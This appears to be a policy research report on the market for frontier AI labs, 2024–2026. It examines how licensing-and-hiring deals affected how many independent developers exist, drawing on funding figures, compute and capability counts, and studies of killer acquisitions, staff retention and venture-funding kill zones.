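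Radical Ventures has invested in more than a dozen companies that build AI models, and its article ends by inviting founders to get in touch, so it has an interest in making the field look active. According to its breakdown of the headline number, neolabs that pursue general intelligence have raised $15 billion, and the rest went to more specialised companies. The established frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, about 27 times as much as the neolabs pursuing general intelligence.

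Thinking Machines Lab is one of the best-funded new labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $12 billion. A co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta within months. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. At least two other researchers left the same week, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

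OpenAI announced no licence and no payment to Thinking Machines' investors. Kahn and Goldman suggest that staff may have left because larger companies could pay more in cash, their shares looked safer, they had more chips, and Thinking Machines had not made its product plans clear. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money. The researcher guessed that OpenAI also wanted to damage the startup's fundraising.

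If that was the aim, it failed. In March 2026 Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, which committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips from early 2027. By then the lab had grown from about 30 employees to about 120 in a year, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*. Unlike Inflection, Thinking Machines lost only a few important people and could replace them, partly because it still had investors willing to pay for chips.

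A ban on licensing-and-hiring deals would not have stopped OpenAI from hiring these people. It might lead large firms to hire more often without a licensing deal, which pays investors nothing but may leave the lab operating. One case is too few to know whether labs usually keep operating after losing staff this way.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, an open-weight model that it trained from scratch. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available and promoted it as easy for customers to adapt, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. The last phase of training used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Inkling ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Thinking Machines has therefore shown that it can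 build a large general-purpose model, but not that it can build a frontier one.

Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and promised to release nothing before a safe superintelligence. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025. SSI refused, and Meta instead hired Gross, who was SSI's chief executive. CTech's *We we know what to do* reports that Sutskever took over the job and told staff and investors that the company was "flattered" by such interest but wanted to finish its work. SSI remained independent of Meta, with $3 billion raised and most of its small team still in place.

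A year later, in July 2026, Nvidia invested several billion dollars in SSI and gave it access to enough chips to increase its compute about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and found real progress. Nvidia is hardly neutral, since it owns part of SSI and supplies its chips, but it risked its own money on that opinion. SSI has still not published a model or a paper.

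Some of the most famous founders are not trying to build a better general-purpose language model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google to start Discovery Loop. The company aims to automate scientific research. By December it had 43 employees and had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

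The table adds two other large neolabs. The dates in its last column come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, and the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Lab | Raised | Aim | Model shown by early December 2026 | FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | Superintelligence, with no products on the way | None | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
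| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | General-purpose open-weight models | Beam 1.0, well below the frontier | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion | General-purpose models that customers can adapt | Inkling, well below the frontier | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | General intelligence learned from experience instead of human data | None | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
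| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Automated research, perhaps using other companies' models | None | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | World models | No frontier model | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

Four of the six aim to build the most capable kind of general-purpose AI, and none has shown a frontier model. Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index. Inkling now scores about 25 on that index, after a change of scale. The fifth-placed model scored 54.

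### Whether new labs can reach the frontier

FutureSearch counts a released model as a frontier model if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, its model counts only if reporting and independent experts establish that it is in that class. On this test, even the best-placed neolab will more likely than not need until 2031 to produce a frontier model.

The total rises if any one of them succeeds, though, and the chance of that is higher than the medians suggest. The lower ends of the ranges give SSI about a 10 per cent chance by November 2027, and Reflection and Thinking Machines the same by the middle of 2028. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of the three had a frontier model by July 2028 would be at least

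1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

The real figure may be lower, because the labs probably depend on some of the same things, such as chip prices and continued investor funding. Even so, a new entrant within two years is a realistic possibility on FutureSearch's own numbers.

FutureSearch is pessimistic mainly because of compute. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 range from 0.028 gigawatts for AMI Labs to 0.9 for Thinking Machines, and total about 1.7 for the six labs. OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts. But the first phase of training for MAI-Base-2 took much less power than these totals suggest a lab needs. Microsoft used 16,000 GB200 chips, and a rack of 72 draws roughly 125 kilowatts, so the chips needed about 0.03 gigawatts before cooling. That is roughly the capacity FutureSearch forecasts for AMI Labs, the smallest of the six.

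A single training run is only part of the cost, because experiments, later training and serving customers also take chips. Frontier models in 2028 will be well ahead of MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft could draw on what it knew about OpenAI's models. Still, Kahn and Goldman called the models of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two young Chinese startups, competitive with those of the three leading American labs. This is some evidence that a new company can get close to the leading labs without the largest budget, though the two startups recruit from a different pool of researchers and so lose fewer people to OpenAI or Meta.

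FutureSearch also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab produces serious results. Reaching the top five gets harder as the leaders speed up, so someone who expects the leaders to progress more slowly should expect neolabs to get there sooner. Discovery Loop and AMI Labs could also meet their own goals without ever ranking in the top five. FutureSearch gives AMI Labs a 15 per cent chance of beating frontier language models on a recognised benchmark by the end of 2027, most likely in a skill such as physical reasoning.

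Alternatively, the neolabs could themselves be absorbed. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* raised this possibility in November 2025, noting that the large firms have the money and chips such startups lack. Radical Ventures treats absorption by a larger company as the base case for a neolab, independent success as the optimistic case and closure as the pessimistic one. FutureSearch puts the chance of an acquihire at about 25 per cent for Reflection AI. Reflection rents its chips for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. All the money it has raised would cover about two and a half years of that rent, with nothing left for other expenses.

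Some neolabs may exist partly because investors hope for a payout like Poolside's, so we can't conclude that the deals did no harm just because the 40 new labs outnumber the few absorbed ones, nor can we credit the deals with all 40. Radical Ventures itself warns that there are few possible buyers, that regulators are paying more attention, and that some deals return little to investors. It names Poolside as an example of a startup that the frontier labs overtook. If nobody wants to hire a neolab's team, the lab may close, which would reduce the number of developers without any deal.

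These records also mostly cover famous people. Reporters followed Shazeer and Luan from job to job, but not the other researchers who moved with them, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the Inflection or Character.AI teams is still together. SSI is even harder to place. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives it an 8 per cent chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026 and a 42 per cent chance of showing nothing by the end of 2028. If SSI does build a frontier model, FutureSearch expects the news to come from leaks and expert assessments, so a count of released models would miss it.

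## Counts: how many frontier developers there are

Counts of AI developers for 2026 range from two to 47, depending on the criteria for inclusion. Most show more developers than in early 2024, when the deals began. This increase doesn't rule out that the deals reduced the number of independent developers, because several of these counts would never have included Inflection, Adept or Character.AI and so couldn't reflect their loss.

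### Every company with a language model

The broadest count comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It reports that the number of developers working on language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, so the average per developer increased from about 2.4 to about 9.6.

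Better record-keeping probably explains part of this rise. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a table of model scores, in which at least sixteen named organisations had released a language model before February 2024, compared with nine in the OECD's count. The table lists new models from only thirteen in the year to 1 September 2026. Epoch concentrates on models that might be near the frontier and leaves out many small developers, so its count of thirteen doesn't refute the OECD's 47. The OECD's count rose while Epoch's fell, most likely because they cover different companies.

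Most of the 47 are also far from the frontier. Their number is some evidence of how easy it is to start selling language models, but it hardly helps in estimating how many companies could be the first to build a dangerous one.

### The best quality for the price

The OECD's second, narrower count includes only developers that make the most capable model on sale at one or more price levels. Their number rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. The eight include large technology firms and specialised AI companies from the United States and China. A developer usually stays in the count for only a few months.

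A company can pass this test with a weak model. Suppose one developer sells a model that scores 60 for $10 and another sells one that scores 40 for $1. If nobody offers a better model at either price, both developers count, although the second may be years behind. The test measures commercial pressure, and its results are consistent with the OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entering it costs so much.

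The test is a poor way to detect the effect of the deals. The OECD takes its prices from APIs, which let other companies' software call a model. Epoch AI lists Inflection-1, Inflection's first model, as having no API, since people could use it only through Inflection's own service. Inflection-1 therefore could not have made Inflection one of the two developers at the start of the count, however good the model was.

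### The largest users of compute

Five American developers probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before it became part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

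| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

Five is simply the number of companies that Epoch chose to follow, so it can't show growth or decline. The estimates are more useful for seeing how evenly the compute is spread. Economists measure this with a concentration index, often called the HHI, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one company has everything, and it is 2,000 for five equal companies. Here it comes to

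28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of developers, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. For these five developers, it is about 4.5.

If SpaceXAI, the fifth-largest developer, joined Google DeepMind, the second-largest, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 25.84 × 10.04 ≈ 520, to about 2,740, and the effective number would fall to 3.7. If Google had absorbed a small lab with 22,000 H100s, the size of the cluster that Inflection was planning in 2023, the index would have risen by less than 20 points.

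The estimates are rough. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch converts into a number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. If the two largest developers were at the top of their ranges and the other three at the bottom, the effective number would be 3.6. The most even distribution that the ranges allow gives about 4.9. The errors are unlikely to all line up in either way, but the uncertainty in the effective number is roughly as large as the change the imagined merger would cause.

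The index also leaves out every other developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover the Chinese labs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that Microsoft's and Amazon's efforts may be large. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If there were five more developers with 300,000 H100-equivalents each, the index would be about 1,510 and the effective number 6.6. The figure of 4.5 therefore describes the distribution among these five, not the number of frontier developers in the world.

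In 2023 Inflection was closer in scale to the largest developers than its later history suggests. Its planned cluster of 22,000 chips would have been about a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year, which Epoch puts at 103,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold over the next two years, so the same cluster would have been little more than 1 per cent of OpenAI's total in December 2025. To remain at a fifth, Inflection would have needed around 370,000 H100-equivalents.

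That would have cost between $7 billion and $19 billion at $50,000 a chip, which is what Poolside needed for its cluster in 2025. The lower figure assumes chips like Nvidia's GB200, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Inflection would have had to raise several times as much money as it ever did, or find a large company to provide the chips.

### Training compute above a legal threshold

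Several laws use training compute as a test because companies can apply it to themselves. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed these thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year and assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 (90 per cent range 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028. Above 10^26, they expected 24 by the end of 2026 (range 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028.

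These numbers exaggerate any growth in the number of developers. They are running totals, so a model stays in them after its developer has given up. They also count models rather than developers, and OpenAI alone released eleven of the models in Epoch's table in the first eight months of 2026. Most importantly, the compute thresholds are fixed while everyone's training runs get bigger. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which counts every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. Their median forecast for the number of models meeting that threshold is stable, at 14 to 16 a year.

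The forecast partly assumes the number of frontier developers, which a count should establish. If the largest training run uses half of the compute that goes into released models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5 per cent, twenty can. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, so they favoured small shares. In half of their simulations the share is below about 16 per cent, which allows for six or more developers. As evidence for the trend, they named xAI, Mistral and Inflection as newcomers at the frontier, although Inflection had stopped competing there a year earlier.

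Thresholds can also leave out some of the best models. Epoch's estimates of training compute are partly guesswork, but some of the differences between models are too large to be estimation errors. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released nine months later, took just under 10^25, about a fiftieth as much, and scored higher on Epoch's index. It would not have crossed even the European threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch's estimate for it, 6.6 × 10^25, is below California's threshold.

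Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. According to a reply in the thread, Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

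If so, Anthropic passes California's test, which requires only one model above the threshold. A lab that built only equivalents of the smaller Claude models would fail it, though its models might be among the best in the world.

### Distance from the best model

The most direct test is to measure what the models can do. The score in Epoch AI's table combines results from many benchmarks, with more weight on the informative ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gaps between developers are easier to understand in months. A developer is at most six months behind if its best model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released six months before.

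The table below applies this rule to Epoch's scores on two dates, shortly before the Inflection deal and at the end of the data. Each row also includes the developers in the rows above it.

| At most this far behind | Developers on 1 March 2024 | Developers on 1 September 2026 | Who joins in the 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 6 months | 2 | 5 | Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba |
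| 7 months | 2 | 8 | SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Meta |
| 11 months | 2 | 10 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

The number of leaders has not changed, but the group within a year of them has grown. The scores are so close that one month makes the difference between counting five developers and counting eight. SpaceXAI missed the six-month test by 0.07 points, and the 90 per cent range of its score is almost four points wide.

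The count depends just as much on the date. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored more than two points higher than any earlier model. On 5 September that became the score to match for the six-month count. Google, Moonshot and Alibaba all had lower scores on 1 September, so unless they released something better in the next few days, the count fell from five to two.

Converting the gaps into time at the average rate of progress, about 14 points a year since late 2024, avoids these jumps. By that measure six developers, now including SpaceXAI, were within six months of the best model on 1 September, and DeepSeek and Meta were just outside. But the count can still fall sharply when a leader's score rises. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mid-September, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Against that score, every developer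 except OpenAI and Anthropic was at least seven months behind with the models it had on 1 September.

Epoch's data includes no 2026 models from Microsoft or Amazon, although Microsoft's recent models might well pass one of the looser tests. It also lacks Safe Superintelligence and the leading developers' unreleased models.

Four of the ten developers in the last row are Chinese: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Without them, the six-month count would be three and the eleven-month count six. Excluding them makes sense for a question about American merger policy, since an American regulator can do little about them, but not for a question about racing. A lab in San Francisco can lose its lead to a lab in Beijing as easily as to one nearby. Moonshot and Alibaba both scored higher on 1 September than SpaceXAI or Meta, two of the five developers with the most compute.

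The categories "Chinese" and "open-weight" only partly overlap. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its best models to itself, and Thinking Machines, an American company, has open-weight models. Epoch estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate counts a model as having caught up when it is not significantly worse than an earlier leader. The gap is six months if the model has to score strictly higher.

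The real gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading labs also don't always release their best models. Epoch puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for safety than most of what the index measures.

Open-weight models don't increase the number of frontier developers. Like Character.AI after its deal, a company that downloads and fine-tunes one of these models has a capable product but depends on someone else to make the next model. It is also uncertain how long the Chinese labs can afford to keep up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

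### How much of the change the deals explain

The figure of two developers in March 2024 is too low to use as a baseline because Epoch had no scores for Inflection's models or for Gemini Ultra, the largest model Google had trained. Simon Willison's informal list from that month is a better baseline. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and, if its claims held up, Inflection as developers with a model in GPT-4's class.

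Two of Willison's five had dropped out by September 2026. Inflection left after its deal with Microsoft. Mistral, a French company, went on releasing models, but its best score in Epoch's table is one that OpenAI had already passed in December 2024, so it was more than 20 months behind. Meanwhile, Moonshot and Alibaba had come within six months of the leader, and five more developers were within eleven months. The changes are therefore

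six-month test: 5 − 2 + 2 = 5

eleven-month test: 5 − 2 + 7 = 10

On either test, at most one departure is due to a licensing-and-hiring deal. Adept and Character.AI were not on Willison's list, and Poolside has no score in Epoch's table.

Even that one departure might have happened without the deal. Mistral, the closest comparison to Inflection among labs that carried on, fell behind anyway. A single comparison proves little, especially since DeepSeek and Moonshot moved closer to the frontier. But Mistral's decline is consistent with what the chips would have cost, and it makes it harder to argue that Inflection would still be near the frontier without the deal.

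The cost of compute explains which companies lead better than it explains how many others there are. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forum post, estimated that a frontier training system cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and would cost $35–45 billion in 2026, and concluded that only five companies in the world could afford one. Epoch follows the same five. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since reached almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Only OpenAI and Anthropic pass the three-month test, and no company with a small budget has joined them.

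Moonshot had no models in Epoch's table before July 2025 but was within six months of the leader a year later, although the post also called the barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for companies without a record of impressive models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took less than 10^25 operations to train. A developer apparently needs tens of billions of dollars to lead but much less to stay within six months of the leader, at least while it can learn from what the leaders have already done.

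Ordinary mergers have had no visible effect on the number. SpaceX had no frontier models of its own when it took over xAI, so the count stayed at one. But xAI is no longer a separate company, and SpaceX has changed how it uses the chips, agreeing to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and renting capacity to Google as well. Moving 300,000 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 estimates lowers the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 4.2. By this calculation, the lease alone has about a third of the effect of the imagined merger with Google DeepMind. The actual change may be smaller because SpaceX is also building more capacity for itself.

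New entry is the largest item in the sum, but of the seven developers that joined Willison's list under the eleven-month test, only Thinking Machines was founded after the Inflection deal in March 2024. The other six already existed and caught up, some with the resources of a parent as large as Meta or Alibaba. The rise in the count is therefore weak evidence that founders can still start a frontier lab from nothing. If Inflection had also kept pace, eleven developers instead of ten would have been within eleven months of the leader.

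## Studies of earlier acquisitions: effects on rivals, staff and new entry

A count of developers can't show how many there would be without the deals. Studies of earlier acquisitions come closer, because economists can compare companies that larger firms bought with similar companies that stayed independent. The samples all end before the first licensing-and-hiring deals of 2024 and cover drug companies and ordinary technology startups, but they are still the best large-scale evidence on whether buyers shut down rivals, how long staff stay, and whether investors keep funding similar companies.

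### Buying a rival to stop its work

A company that already sells a drug gains less from a similar new drug than a newcomer would, because many of the new drug's sales would replace its own. It also has the most to lose if someone else launches the new drug. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) argue that such a company may buy the newcomer just to drop its project. Their example is Questcor, which had an American monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it.

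To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease by the same mechanism. After a purchase without overlap, a project showed some sign of development in 17.5 per cent of years. After an overlapping purchase the figure was 13.4 per cent. Suppose that overlapping purchases are a mixture, in which buyers stop a share *v* of the projects at once and develop the others as often as they develop non-overlapping ones. Then

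13.4 = *v* × 0 + (1 − *v*) × 17.5, so *v* ≈ 23 per cent

Overlapping purchases made up 22.7 per cent of the total, so about 5.3 per cent of all purchases were killer acquisitions. Using projects that nobody bought as the comparison raises the estimate to 7.4 per cent.

The pattern of the deals suggests that buyers did this deliberately. Development fell mainly where few drugs competed and the buyer's own patent had many years left. Overlapping purchases clustered just below the price at which American law requires companies to notify the authorities, while other purchases did not. Of the projects in deals just below that threshold, 1.8 per cent reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent just above it.

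Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the buyers were acquiring companies that were already failing. If so, development should have slowed before the purchase and overlapping deals should have been cheaper, but the researchers found neither.

The evidence for killer acquisitions in technology is weaker. Barnett (2024) argues that the case against large firms buying startups rests on theoretical models and ambiguous findings from a small part of the drug industry. Latham and colleagues studied 409 acquisitions by Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon between 2009 and 2020 and, according to Network Law Review, found that few could have been killer acquisitions.

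The AI deals of 2024 don't fit it well either. Several developers had models comparable to GPT-4 by then, so a buyer that eliminated one small lab would have protected little of its own profit and shared the benefit with its other rivals. The fees for Inflection and Adept were far below those labs' last valuations, though Character.AI's investors received a large premium. On the test Cunningham and colleagues used, two of the three deals therefore look more like the purchase of a struggling company than the drug deals did, although a licence fee is not the price of a whole company.

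However, the share of killer acquisitions is a poor guide to the number of developers lost. Cunningham and colleagues don't count a purchase as a killer acquisition if the drug company completes the project it bought. But if Microsoft hires a lab's team to build better models, there is still one fewer independent developer.

### How long the staff stay

The drug acquisitions and the AI deals differ most in what happened to staff. Only 22 per cent of the inventors at the acquired drug companies that Cunningham and colleagues studied went to work for the buyer, and those who moved produced about 30 per cent fewer patents in the five years after the acquisition than in the five years before. In the AI deals, the buyers hired most of the staff, or at least the leading researchers, and gave them new models to build.

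Technology companies are a closer comparison. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records on 3,700 young high-tech companies that were acquired between 1990 and 2011. About 230,000 of their employees moved to the buyers, an average of 62 per company, which is close to Inflection's seventy. Kim matched each of them by earnings, age and gender with a regular hire who joined the same buyer in the same year. Within the first year, 34 per cent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires. At those rates, a team of seventy would lose about 24 people in the first year if acquired and about eight if hired normally.

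Kim's explanation is that the acquired employees never chose their new employer. To test it, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by how often people who left it joined other startups. Employees whose startup scored higher than the buyer were about 50 per cent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired employees. Among ordinary hires, who had known what they were choosing, a similar mismatch made no difference. The records don't show whether people resigned or were dismissed, though acquired employees and ordinary hires who left were about equally likely to become unemployed.

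People who move in a licensing-and-hiring deal accept individual offers, so on Kim's theory they should stay longer than employees in an ordinary acquisition. But their choice is limited when the alternative is a lab that has lost its research team. The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), adds that the gap is smaller when the founders remain together and when the buyer keeps the startup as a separate unit. Microsoft initially met the first condition, since both of the Inflection founders it hired went on to lead its AI work. Character.AI's best-known founder left Google within two years.

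The number of developers depends partly on whether people who leave an acquired company start new ones. Kim (2022), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially increase the rate at which employees found companies, inside and outside the startup's industry. Highly skilled employees account for a disproportionate share of these founders. One likely reason is that the buyer has its own priorities and doesn't pursue their ideas. Former employees of an absorbed lab may therefore start new ones after a few years, although starting a company is much easier than paying for a frontier training run.

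### Whether investors stay away

*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how acquisitions by a large platform such as Facebook could discourage investment in similar startups, even though a high sale price might be expected to encourage it. Learning to use a new platform takes effort, so its keenest early users will wait if they expect the incumbent to buy the newcomer and adopt its best features. The newcomer then attracts fewer users and is worth less on its own. The incumbent, as the only serious bidder, can offer a low price, and investors see little reason to fund the next newcomer.

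Kamepalli and colleagues compared venture capital funding before and after major purchases by Google and Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, investment in similar startups fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20 per cent. After other software acquisitions, investment rose by more than 40 per cent. They rightly call this evidence only suggestive, since the list in their 2021 slides contains just nine purchases, from YouTube in 2006 to Apigee in 2016.

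Larger studies have since reached the same conclusion. Koski, Kässi and Braesemann (2026), in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, examined 742 product markets in the United States and Europe from 2003 to 2021. Fewer new companies entered a market and venture funding declined after one of six technology giants bought a company there. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, studied several hundred purchases by five of the same firms and also found a clear fall in investment. Koski and colleagues note that investors may have pulled back because they had hoped to sell to the same buyer and it chose another startup, rather than because they feared the giants.

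In the main opposing study, *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (2025), Jin, Leccese and Wagman matched 2,023 American startups acquired between 2014 and 2016 with similar ones that remained independent. They used the companies' written descriptions to identify other startups in nearly the same business. Average venture investment in these startups tripled after an acquisition, and the chance that a new startup would raise money rose by almost 7 per cent. Jin and colleagues think investors take a sale as a sign that a field is worth entering. Jin once worked for Amazon, and Jin and Wagman have both consulted for companies covered by the study.

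They found no significant difference when the buyer was a technology giant, but the sample may be too small to reveal one. In earlier work, they found that the five largest technology companies made only 1.42 per cent of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. If the share was similar here, the sample contains about 29 purchases by those companies. Prado and Bauer studied such buyers specifically and found increases. ITIF's *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023) reports that the number of American venture deals in the same segment rose by about 8 per cent in each of the next two quarters. Koski and colleagues, however, report that the effect disappeared after a few quarters.

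Acquisitions in general seem to attract investment to a field, but those by the largest firms seem to reduce it after a brief rise. The prospect of a sale may still encourage people to found companies. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate by Eisfeld that a ban on startup acquisitions would reduce the number of new business-software companies by 8 to 20 per cent. This estimate is compatible with a fall in funding after an individual purchase, because founders and investors respond to the chance of a sale years before it happens.

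The assumptions of the kill-zone model fit frontier AI poorly. A business can switch language models more easily than a person can leave a social network that their friends use, and a language model doesn't become much more useful as more people use it. Labs also have several possible buyers, so they can turn one down, as Safe Superintelligence did with Meta. Investors have put billions into new labs since the deals began, which makes a severe kill zone unlikely, but the general boom in AI investment could be hiding a milder one.

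### Hiring a team to keep it from others

A buyer can also profit from hiring people it doesn't especially need. In Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu's model of "talent hoarding", either of two competing firms can buy a startup from an unrelated market, and the startup's team would make the buyer more competitive. A firm may buy the startup partly to keep the team from its rival, even if the team was doing more valuable work at the startup. The harm comes from rivalry between the two large firms, so it can occur even if the startup threatens neither of them.

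In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke describe another motive. A startup may be the only other employer that can make full use of a certain kind of specialist. A large firm that buys the startup and closes it gains monopsony power, the power of an employer with few rivals to hold down pay. The employees may be worse off, and society may lose the work they would have done. This motive applies only if the startup was the closest competitor for their labour.

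That condition doesn't seem to hold for well-known AI researchers, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and several new labs all compete to hire them. It may hold for people with rarer or less marketable skills. Talent hoarding is more plausible, because a few rich companies are competing closely and a leading researcher could help any of them. Google had a reason to keep Noam Shazeer away from OpenAI whatever it planned for him, but there is no direct evidence that this was why it paid for the Character.AI deal. Any benefit from keeping him away lasted less than two years.

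Pittock describes an argument that hoarding employees is wasteful but doesn't harm competition because employees, unlike a factory, can leave. That is a fair point about the researchers, but their leaving the buyer doesn't restore their original lab.

### Mergers in substance, or rescues

The argument that licensing-and-hiring deals are mergers starts from the payment to the lab, which ordinary recruiting doesn't involve. Pittock argues that such a payment can work like paying a rival to stop competing. Fridman adds that companies have used a similar manoeuvre under American law before. The merger law of 1914 covered purchases of shares but not of assets, until Congress closed the gap in 1950. She thinks a lab's know-how is also an asset, so regulators should review these deals in advance. In her view, they should review even deals that turn out to help competition, because separating two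 organisations afterwards is so difficult. Separating out a team that has worked inside Microsoft for a year would be harder than separating out a factory.

A lab that can't pay for its next training run will leave the frontier whatever regulators decide. Blocking the deal would then scatter a team that works well together and leave investors with nothing, without saving a competitor. Jin and colleagues cite a model by Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino in which a purchase allows a project to continue when its owner could not have financed it. Barnett argues that restricting sales would reduce the number of startups, because venture capitalists fund them largely in the expectation of selling them. In a 2020 survey that Jin and colleagues cite, 58 per cent of American entrepreneurs expected to sell eventually to an established company. The payouts from a sale can also finance new companies, as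 they did when early PayPal employees started their own.

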